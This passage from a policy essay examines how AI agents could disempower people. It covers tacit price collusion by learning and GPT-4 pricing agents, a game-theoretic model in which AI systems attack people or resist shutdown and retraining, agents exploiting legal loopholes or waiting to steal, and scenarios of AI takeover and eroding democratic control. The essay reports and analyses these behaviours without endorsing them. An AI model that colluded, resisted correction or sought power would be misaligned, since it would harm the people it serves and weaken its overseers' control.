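Controls on chips and power also can't easily target a single agent. If a government cuts off a data centre to stop one faulty pricing agent, it also stops a hospital's ordering system that runs there. The more people depend on the agents, the less credible the threat of a shutdown becomes. Physical controls are therefore better suited to deciding how much AI there is and who may run it than to deciding how it trades.

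### High prices without an agreement

Even if every agent in the food trade were registered, stayed within its limits and kept perfect records, the pricing agents of two rival wholesalers could still overcharge schools by learning not to compete.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 how this can happen. They had two simple learning programs set prices for competing products over and over. The programs started by trying prices more or less at random and gradually came to favour those that had earned most. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result as

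Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the profit the programs earned, π_N is the profit under normal competition and π_M is the profit if both acted as one monopolist. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. With three sellers the average fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

The programs had also learned to retaliate. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its own price for several rounds, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, which is also why members of a human cartel keep to the agreed price.

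It took these programs hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about real shops. Better evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues (2024) studied after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of its users, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, and may have misclassified some stations. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, by about 28 percent in a 2020 version of the study. The rise began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs needing time to learn. Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain why only stations with competitors gained, because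 it should have helped isolated stations too.

Fish and colleagues (2024) told pricing agents running on GPT-4 to seek long-term profit, and the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, and some agents mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans.

Prices can also stay high without the threat of retaliation. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that algorithms may stop experimenting too early to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. In another study, by Dou and colleagues, trading algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trades after random noise made a few of them look bad.

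Competition law in America and Europe mostly targets agreements. Rivals are forbidden to agree on a price, but a firm that independently charges a high price generally breaks no law, even if it expects the others to do the same. This distinction works reasonably well for people because a cartel usually needs meetings or messages, which investigators can find. Two programs that learn from each other's public prices leave no such evidence.

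Recent laws and cases deal mostly with shared software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and proposed a settlement in November 2025 that restricts the software's use of competing landlords' private data. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids rivals to use a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and New York has restricted landlords' use of such software. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same pricing software as one another, because the licences did not by themselves restrain competition. If each wholesaler used its own agent and only public prices, none of these rules would clearly apply.

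Market rules could work where a ban on agreements between sellers doesn't. Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied online platforms that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. This gives sellers more reason to undercut each other, and it lowered prices in their simulations even when the sellers used learning algorithms. Regulators could also require pricing software to keep experimenting, which according to Abada and Lambin pushes prices back towards the competitive level. Neither method depends on proving intent, but someone must have power over the platform or the software to apply it.

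### Power over other people

A platform that can lower prices by choosing which sellers customers see can also favour its own products. Every other control point can be misused too. A register that shows whom each agent acts for would also show the government what its citizens buy, read and ask for. A bank that can stop a faulty agent can also stop one that belongs to a political opponent. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze the accounts of people linked to a protest by lorry drivers. Almost two years later, long after the protest had ended, a federal court found that invoking those powers had been unreasonable. If people did nearly everything through agents, losing a registration could shut them out of far more than a bank account.

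This objection is serious, but it applies much more to some control points than to others. The market-wide trading halt in American stocks follows a published formula and stops everyone for the same length of time, so whoever operates it has little opportunity to favour anybody. The power to revoke one agent's code is different because revocation affects a particular person and may last indefinitely. Legislators could allow short, general halts to happen automatically and require a court's approval to cut off an individual for longer. They could also separate the powers so that the body that keeps the register can't block payments and the banks can't read the whole register.

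The exchanges themselves drafted the published formulas for overnight price limits, and the SEC received no comments before approving them. The rule is probably harmless, but if rules for agents were made the same way, the companies that run the platforms, identity systems and data centres would draft them. The farmers and schools would have the formal right to comment, but they would need people who understood the proposal well enough to use it.

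## Property rights and a legal order shared by people and AI agents

Farmers and schools would depend less on the drafting and policing of market rules if AI agents had their own reasons to uphold the law. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* excerpts a 2009 blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer their new neighbours, so they mostly care whether the neighbours respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people using the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on what they own, though not at the centre of events.

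Suppose the owner of the small dairy has sold her herd and lives on dividends and the rent from a field. The wholesaler's agents might be strong enough to take the field. But they have contracts with farms, insurers and power companies, some of which are more powerful than the wholesaler. If courts let the strong take from the weak, the agents could no longer rely on those contracts. The same reasoning helps to explain why people today can own things even though everyone else together could easily overpower them.

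The argument has three premises: people and agents live under one legal order, agents cannot easily exclude people from it, and agents have something to lose if it breaks down.

### One law for people and agents

Courts currently treat an AI system as its owner's property, and its deals bind the person or company it acts for. Agents' contracts therefore fall under the same law as everyone else's, but agents don't necessarily depend on it. Nobody would go to court over 14 cents, the average payment on the x402 protocol. Software can hold a buyer's money until the data arrives, and agents can refuse to deal with partners that have cheated before. The more deals agents enforce in these ways, the less they would lose if courts stopped working. They would still need courts, or some other force, for land, power stations and long supply contracts, where one side could keep what it holds.

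The separate agent markets that Tomašev and colleagues describe would weaken this premise. A market with its own currency and its own way of settling disputes could keep working even if people outside it lost their property. Its designers could reduce this danger by sending large disputes to the ordinary courts, so that agents and people relied on the same judges.

### What it costs to leave people out

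Legal systems have often protected contracts among some people while denying others the same protection. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced sales and mortgages of enslaved people, who had no property rights of their own. In 1913, South Africa barred most Black people from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country. The law stayed in force until 1991, while white South Africans continued to buy land, borrow money and sue one another. Because the restrictions were based on race, white owners had little reason to fear that they would lose their own rights.

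The Portuguese Inquisition fits Hanson's argument better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a historian's account of how inquisitors targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned and used it to find more victims. Creditors couldn't recover loans to imprisoned merchants, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures damaged trade generally, as Hanson's reasoning would predict, but this didn't save the victims. The Inquisition kept the property while the whole country bore the damage to trade, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. A group of AI agents might likewise seize human property because it would keep the gains, even if agents as a whole lost by it.

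Foreign merchants suffered in Portugal because their debtors were among the victims. Hanson's retirees would mostly be owed money, so firms that stopped paying them rent and dividends would become richer. People would be somewhat safer if AI-run firms had also lent them money against their land, because a seizure could then hurt the lenders. Registers that show who owns each agent could make people less safe, because they would make human property easy to single out.

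Some groups have kept their property, or been compensated for it, after losing a political argument or the ability to work. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament, where slave owners had allies, set aside £20 million to compensate them and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Retired people keep what they own, but they can vote, and most workers have a reason to protect retired people's property because they expect to retire one day. AI agents will never become human, so they would lack that reason to protect human owners.

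In these cases, weak owners were safest when they had political influence or when others couldn't be sure of escaping the same treatment, and a shared legal order alone did not protect them.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

An AI system has little to lose under current law, because its owner can delete it and take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict likely once AI systems have goals that clash with people's, can plan around what people will do, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning. Fines or other punishments would not deter such systems if they already expected people to shut them down.

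Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between people and AI. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an attack by AI means permanently disempowering people. They score each outcome by how much of its goals each side achieves.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
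| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking too brings 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side doesn't attack, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred the 3,000 from peace.

A right not to be deleted would be an unreliable remedy. In the model, people could still make AI work for them but would have to treat it better, which gives AI 1,500 and people 3,500. AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. This works only if AI gets more than 1,000 and people get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving AI alone, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both conditions. AI would also have reason to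 doubt that people would respect the right, since they would gain by violating it.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating the payment, and the right to sue would discourage people from threatening to destroy the AI unless it accepted a bad deal. They don't suggest giving AI every human right, and they expect that some, such as political rights or a right to reproduce, could make people less safe.

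In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every completed trade, compared with 1 if they don't trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Peace then yields more than conquest because trade can continue, while a seizure happens only once.

The result depends on how patient both sides are. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which is treating a future gain as worth less than the same gain today, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. Larger trades would help, but the gain from attacking may grow too, because trade makes both sides richer and leaves more to seize. The model keeps that gain fixed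 at 5,000.

Mutual attack also remains possible. A side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 if it attacks and nothing if it tries to trade, so contract rights help only if each side expects the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think law can help create this expectation. A contract not to fight would not be enough, since the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

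They also cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Hindu and Muslim traders both had something to sell, and people might have nothing to sell to AI agents.

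### When people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein say AI could buy people's land and other resources, but accept that this trade would end once the resources had changed hands. Their argument for lasting safety therefore depends on human work staying valuable to AI. It could stay valuable even if AI did every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may need only half an hour to prepare her own tax return, but she could earn $500 in that time, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to look after its servers and use the chips it saves for something more valuable.

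Rights protect people only if people don't use up whatever AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. If energy were the scarce resource, AI would do better to maintain its own servers and take the energy people consume. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights would then stop protecting people.

Hanson's argument relies on agents' need to trade safely with one another, so it doesn't depend on what people contribute. Salib and Goldstein's game can't test this argument because it treats all AI systems as one player. *Against Coercion* (2026) is closer to Hanson, arguing that AI systems would value legal rights as protection from other AI systems as well as from people. It proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing power it needs, and that nobody should be able to take them away. This would give AI systems a strong stake in the law,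 but courts would lose one of their most effective penalties, and people would lose much of the control that chips and data centres give them.

Critics worry that AI rights could make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that courts already balance one person's rights against another's and could do the same between people and AI. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it. The law could combine these ideas by letting an operator stop a suspect system immediately and having a court then decide whether it may run again. Requiring the hearing first would be dangerous, because a hearing could take months and an agent can do great damage in minutes.

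### Companies owned by people and run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more limited kind of legal standing, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give a managing AI a digital key, and the manager could issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows spending up to $100 or one that allows only reading messages. Only actions signed with one of these keys would count as the company's. Other parties could check the company and the agent's authority in a public register.

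An A-corp, a company managed by an AI, is meant to connect every action to a human owner and to give courts something to penalise when nobody can tell whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen. If any agent with a valid key causes harm, the A-corp pays. The managing AI needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has reason to give wide powers only to agents it trusts. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money, so that those that survive have agents working towards consistent goals.

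The penalty can't exceed what the A-corp owns unless a court makes its owners pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested. Suppose an A-corp owns $100,000 and courts detect 1.8 percent of harmful dealings, the share the wholesaler's supervisors found with an AI filter. The expected penalty for one harmful dealing is then at most $1,800, so a fraud worth $5,000 would be profitable on average. Arbel and colleagues say that courts could hold owners liable if they had given the A-corp too little money, and that legislators could end limited liability if it worked badly.

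An A-corp also gives its AI managers less to lose than Salib and Goldstein's property rights would, because the owner could take all the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might instead let successful managers spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If many A-corps profited from a stable legal order, they might also act together against an AI that threatened it. This resembles Hanson's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the companies would defend people whose property none of them needed.

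Critics could object that A-corps would speed up the disempowerment they are meant to make safer, because each successful A-corp would put more of the economy under AI management. Arbel and colleagues reply that automation will produce large profits with or without A-corps, and that without them the money may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and voters could ban them from critical sectors or limit their size until they had proved trustworthy.

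This reply is convincing when the alternative is a few AI companies owning everything, but it depends on voters keeping their influence over governments. It also doesn't address speed. If A-corps make it easier and less risky to put AI in charge of a business, more owners will probably do so sooner, leaving people less time to pass the taxes and limits that the reply relies on.

### Living on capital

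Since people would own the A-corps, they might still do well if AI ran most of the economy. Beren Millidge describes this hope in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), where people would contribute little or nothing to production but collect most of the gains because they owned the capital. Millidge considers this possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome for humans, but argues against relying on it.

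One difficulty is owning the right assets. An index fund buys a small part of every company on a list, so its investors share in general growth without having to pick winners. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment paper cite Millidge's essay to argue that sharing in growth this way is hard while technology is transforming the economy. Much of the growth may come from companies not yet on any list.

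Davidson replied that people could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients now, and that only badly misaligned AI would prevent this. The paper's defenders answered that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Securities law, rather than misalignment, excluded them by limiting who may buy shares in private companies. Even if these companies later sold shares to the public, small investors would have missed their early growth.

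Another participant in the debate pointed out that such restrictions would apply to AI systems at least as much as to people. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest early, instead of transferring it to AI. The dairy's owner would still not be one of those early investors.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI could build up wealth of its own. Davidson expects competition between copies to keep AI wages near running costs, which would leave AI nothing to save. A critic replied that by the same argument companies couldn't grow, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. An AI-run firm might also count spending on its managers' goals as a business expense, leaving little reported income for a government to tax.

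Owning something doesn't guarantee a say in how others use it. Defenders of the paper point out that the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Shareholders in a company that only its AI managers understand could similarly keep receiving dividends but lose their say in how the company is run.

### A falling share and falling wealth

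The dairy's owner could grow richer every year while her share of the economy shrank. Suppose people start with 95 units of capital and AI systems control 5 units for their own purposes. People's capital grows by 3 percent a year and the AI systems' capital grows by 10 percent.

| Year | People's capital | AI's capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 172 | 34 | 84% |
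| 50 | 416 | 587 | 42% |
| 100 | 1,826 | 68,903 | 2.6% |

AI overtakes people after about 45 years, but people's wealth never falls. After a century they have 19 times as much as they started with.

People's share could fall even if they invested better. If both sides earned 10 percent a year, but people spent an amount equal to 7 percent of their capital each year and AI reinvested everything, the table would look the same. People who live on their capital, as Hanson's retirees do, will fall behind any owner that saves more. They keep their share only if they earn higher returns, own the fast-growing capital themselves or receive some of its profits through taxes.

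How much the falling share matters depends on what people want to buy. If AI makes medicine and entertainment cheaper, people with a tiny share could live better than anyone does today. Land is different because its supply is nearly fixed. Suppose its price rises in line with total capital, which grows about tenfold in the first 50 years of the example. People's capital grows only 4.4-fold, so it buys about 44 percent as much land as at the start. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute. A falling share can also reduce people's influence well before it affects their comfort, because others can outbid them for companies, lawyers and political advertising.

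People who live on capital also have more to fear from a single theft. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in savings, while a retiree has $1 million and lives on a 5 percent return, also $50,000 a year. If someone takes half of each person's savings, the worker loses the equivalent of a year's pay but keeps earning, while the retiree's income falls permanently to $25,000. Davidson asked why property rights would matter more than they do now, since the state already has to enforce all of them. The reply from the paper's side was that most people today could recover from one failure of enforcement by working, but people whose work nobody needed could not.

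### Agents built to obey the law

Developers could also try to build agents that respect property even when stealing would benefit them. Arbel and colleagues cite *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would leave the dairy owner's field alone even if nobody could catch it, whereas an agent that responds only to penalties would take the field if it expected to gain more than the likely fine.

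Such an agent would have to follow the purpose of a law as well as its wording. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) describes Eurisko, an early AI program that won a fleet-building competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Agents that treated property law this way could make people's land useless to them while they still legally owned it, for example by buying every road to it. Developers may also be unable to tell a law-abiding agent from one that is waiting for a safe opportunity to steal.

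Firms with law-following agents could lose business to firms whose agents merely avoid getting caught, as in Hendrycks's argument about natural selection. Governments could require every agent to follow the law, and banks and registries could refuse to deal with agents that hadn't passed a compliance test. Courts would still have to punish firms that cheated, so law-following agents would reduce the need for enforcement but not end it.

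A perfectly law-abiding agent would obey even a law that took people's property. South Africa's 1913 land act was a valid statute, so such an agent would have refused to register a Black family's purchase of a farm. Although law-following agents can protect the dairy owner's field from theft, a legislature that no longer needs her support could still take it by law.

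## Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work

Most governments would take some risk today if they seized the dairy owner's field by law, because people like her pay for the state, fight for it and staff its offices. Rulers who needed this support usually had to offer something in return. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) recounts historians' argument that people in early modern England and France demanded a say in government when kings tried to tax them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted for the Vietnam War was old enough to vote.

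Officials have influence because they can refuse orders. In March 1920, right-wing plotters occupied Berlin and declared themselves the government of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored them, the central bank would not pay them, and a general strike stopped the city. The plotters gave up within a week.

Dependence doesn't always make governments accountable, however. Ross quotes the scholar John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand a say in how governments spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

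### A state that runs on agents

If AI takes over most work, taxes on wages can no longer pay for the state. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of GDP:

T = L/(1 + εL)

Here L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. With ε = 1, the limit is 37.5 percent of GDP if labour earns 60 percent of income, about 9 percent if it earns 10 percent, and 1 percent if it earns 1 percent. The government would then have to rely mainly on taxes from AI-run firms or their owners, and would lose little revenue if every worker refused to pay.

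Administration could change in the same way. A benefits office's agent might settle claims with the agents of claimants and their banks, perhaps faster and more fairly than today's offices do. But fewer people would be able to refuse an unlawful order. Suppose such an order needs 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. Someone will almost certainly expose it. If ten officials and obedient agents can carry out the order, the chance of exposure falls to about 10 percent. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) raises a similar worry, that computing could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions.

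### What oil does to governments

No state yet depends on AI for its income, but some depend largely on oil, which brings in a great deal of money and employs few people. Political scientists call these rentier states. Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and rated democracy from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich industrial countries, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier.

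A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Farm exports did not have this effect. Farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly, so the difference suggests that the effect depends on whether a government can collect wealth without its people's work.

Ross also looked for the reasons behind oil's apparent effect. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to become more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 17 percent. Public spending and military spending each accounted for a further, smaller part. But when Ross compared each country only with itself over time, oil's effect was no longer statistically significant, so some lasting difference between oil states and others could explain the earlier result.

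Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. They followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in only eight countries, rose in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in statistical tests that allowed for lasting differences between countries.

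*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that oil began to harm democracy only around 1980. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had missed this partly because they compared many oil states only with their own past. Most of those states had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had democratised much more.

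The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and freedom. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the harm to democracy is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence that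 oil stabilises authoritarian rule, even though researchers don't agree that a general "curse" exists. Oil money probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

Accountability can also recover when oil income runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers, and protests for democracy had become more common. Unlike oil income, income from AI-run firms has no obvious reason to run out.

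Oil states still need workers and soldiers. In 1978 the Shah of Iran had a large oil income and one of the best-equipped armies in the region. Strikes by oil workers cut off most oil exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. A government that used AI to run all its wells, offices and weapons would not have faced either problem, so comparisons with oil states may understate the danger.

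### Whether strong institutions are enough

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl credits its existing institutions, which kept officials and businesses from competing for the money, and its wealth, which meant the government didn't urgently need a new source of income. Wealth does seem to matter. In Ross's model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

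Comparing towns within Brazil provides a better test than studying a single country as a whole. A legal formula gives coastal towns royalties from offshore oil according to their location and population, so mayors can't influence how much they get. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) followed 939 municipalities through four elections between 2000 and 2012. Where institutions were already weak, a large rise in royalties (one standard deviation) increased the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points. These mayors hired more staff and spent more on their campaigns. Where institutions were already strong, the money made no clear difference.

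But Bhavnani and colleagues measured the strength of institutions mainly by how much local tax a municipality collected in 2000. Municipalities that taxed more may have resisted the effects of oil money because their institutions were better, or because they still relied on residents who expected something for their taxes. A second measure, the number of local councils overseeing schools, security and planning, gave similar results, which favours the first explanation, although the data on councils began only after the royalties did.

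Other cases don't fit a simple rule. Botswana has depended heavily on diamonds and has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. Timor-Leste became a stable democracy although it began with weak institutions and relied on oil more than almost any other country. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, partly financed by oil, but is no longer one.

Norway shows that a well-governed state can receive a great deal of extra money without neglecting its citizens. But Norwegians still did most of the country's work and paid substantial taxes, and fuel exports were about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. We therefore can't infer from Norway's example how such a state would treat citizens it could do without.

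### How British kings lost their power

Heads of government might believe they would be safe even if citizens were not. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment paper see a warning in the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name. It descends from officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century, when kings had a large say in what these officials collected and could spend the proceeds. On this account, kings gradually lost that power while keeping their title.

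A critic replies that monarchs' loss of power was neither gradual nor subtle. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649. His son returned to the throne with less power, and James II lost the throne in 1688 after another conflict with Parliament. The American colonies won their independence by war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. On this reading, the modern equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

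Each account explains part of the history. Revolt decided the major confrontations, but some powers lapsed through disuse. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, though the right to refuse still exists. Money connects the two accounts, because after 1688 Parliament granted much of the royal income for short periods. Kings had to keep coming back for more, and power moved towards the people they depended on.

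A president at the head of an AI-run government could gradually lose power without noticing, even if every agent obeys. Presidents who approve whatever the agents prepare, because they lack the staff to prepare anything else, may find after twenty years that they can't refuse. To check that they still can, they would need to reject proposals from time to time and see whether the government could carry out a different plan.

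If power changes hands only through force or the threat of it, obedient AI would keep the president in charge. The main dangers would then be AI that seeks power and, for everyone except the president, having no way to remove the president. English rebels could defeat a king because they could raise their own army, but a population facing automated police and soldiers might not have that option.

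Kings also gave up power because writers persuaded them or their courts that they should. AI advisers could likewise persuade a president to give up power. The critic expects this to be less of a danger if people can pay for equally persuasive AI to argue the other side, since even a small share of the resources may be enough to hold an audience.

### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models read and write. With a 10 percent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Each country would collect the tax on AI used there, so even a country without data centres or AI companies would get revenue.

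Cloud companies, which own the computers, would check the AI companies' figures. They would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount for each type of model, a method Norway uses to stop oil companies from understating their income. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last method would work today. Firms could also avoid the tax by running open models on their own machines, and the United States might threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together and that governments keep a register of advanced chips.

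The tax would miss most dealing between AI agents because it would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. The wholesaler's million dealings a day would therefore go untaxed. A tax on computation would cover them, but a company that halved the computation needed for a task would also halve its tax on that task.

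A government has good reason to enforce a tax that pays for its own agents, even if it needs nobody's work. Citizens would have more trouble making it share the money. Irwin and colleagues warn that a state living on AI revenue could neglect its people, as some oil states do, and they want legislation passed before governments lose interest. But a law may not be enough. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could still pressure politicians at elections, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends.

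### Constitutional limits, human offices and votes

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that deal with long-term problems, so that only a large majority could change them. It would also require people to deliberate on some important decisions, even if AI could decide better, because people lose the ability to govern when they stop practising it. In Sahoo's simulations, milder reforms such as a right to contest decisions delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. The equations are speculative, so these figures are not forecasts.

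Courts enforce constitutions, but they rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If AI agents did that work, they would have to refuse unconstitutional orders, even from the president. Anyone who could retrain the agents could remove this safeguard. A constitution could therefore require the legislature and the courts to approve any change to the agents, and give each its own technical staff and means of blocking an update.

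Requiring judges, military commanders and heads of tax agencies to be human would help only if they could say no. They would need time to consider a case, staff who don't depend on the agents' summaries, and a way to keep services running after they refuse. Other institutions would have to enforce the rule by treating any act that lacks the required human approval as invalid. For example, a bank could refuse to release public money, and weapons could require a code held by a human officer. If the bank and the weapons ran on agents under the same control, the human signature could become a formality.

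Votes are easier to enforce when the government loses power if nobody acts. From 1689, Parliament kept control of the army partly by passing the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time. An AI-run agency's authority could likewise expire unless voters or their representatives renewed it. Parliament's rule worked because officers and paymasters took it seriously. Data centre operators would similarly have to cut off an AI-run agency whose authority had lapsed, and they would need protection from a government that ordered them not to.

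Citizens could use their own agents to search budgets, contracts and court records for signs of abuse, which few people have time to do now. This would make abuses much easier to find, but the government could withhold the records. Publicity alone also doesn't stop abuse, so a court, a legislature or an electorate must be able to act on what the agents find. All of these measures would be easier to establish while governments still need people to run them.

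### Government positions in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

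Such an agreement could reduce the danger of AI escaping control, but its effect on citizens would depend on which humans kept control. A president who personally commanded every AI agent in the government would satisfy the principle just as much as a parliament would.

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These measures concern how companies manage their AI and do not address what the government may do with it.

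As AI takes over work that soldiers and officials could once refuse to do, some of their power to refuse may pass to the companies that supply the AI, whose managers citizens don't elect. One such company, Anthropic, asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

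## How weak states survive among strong ones

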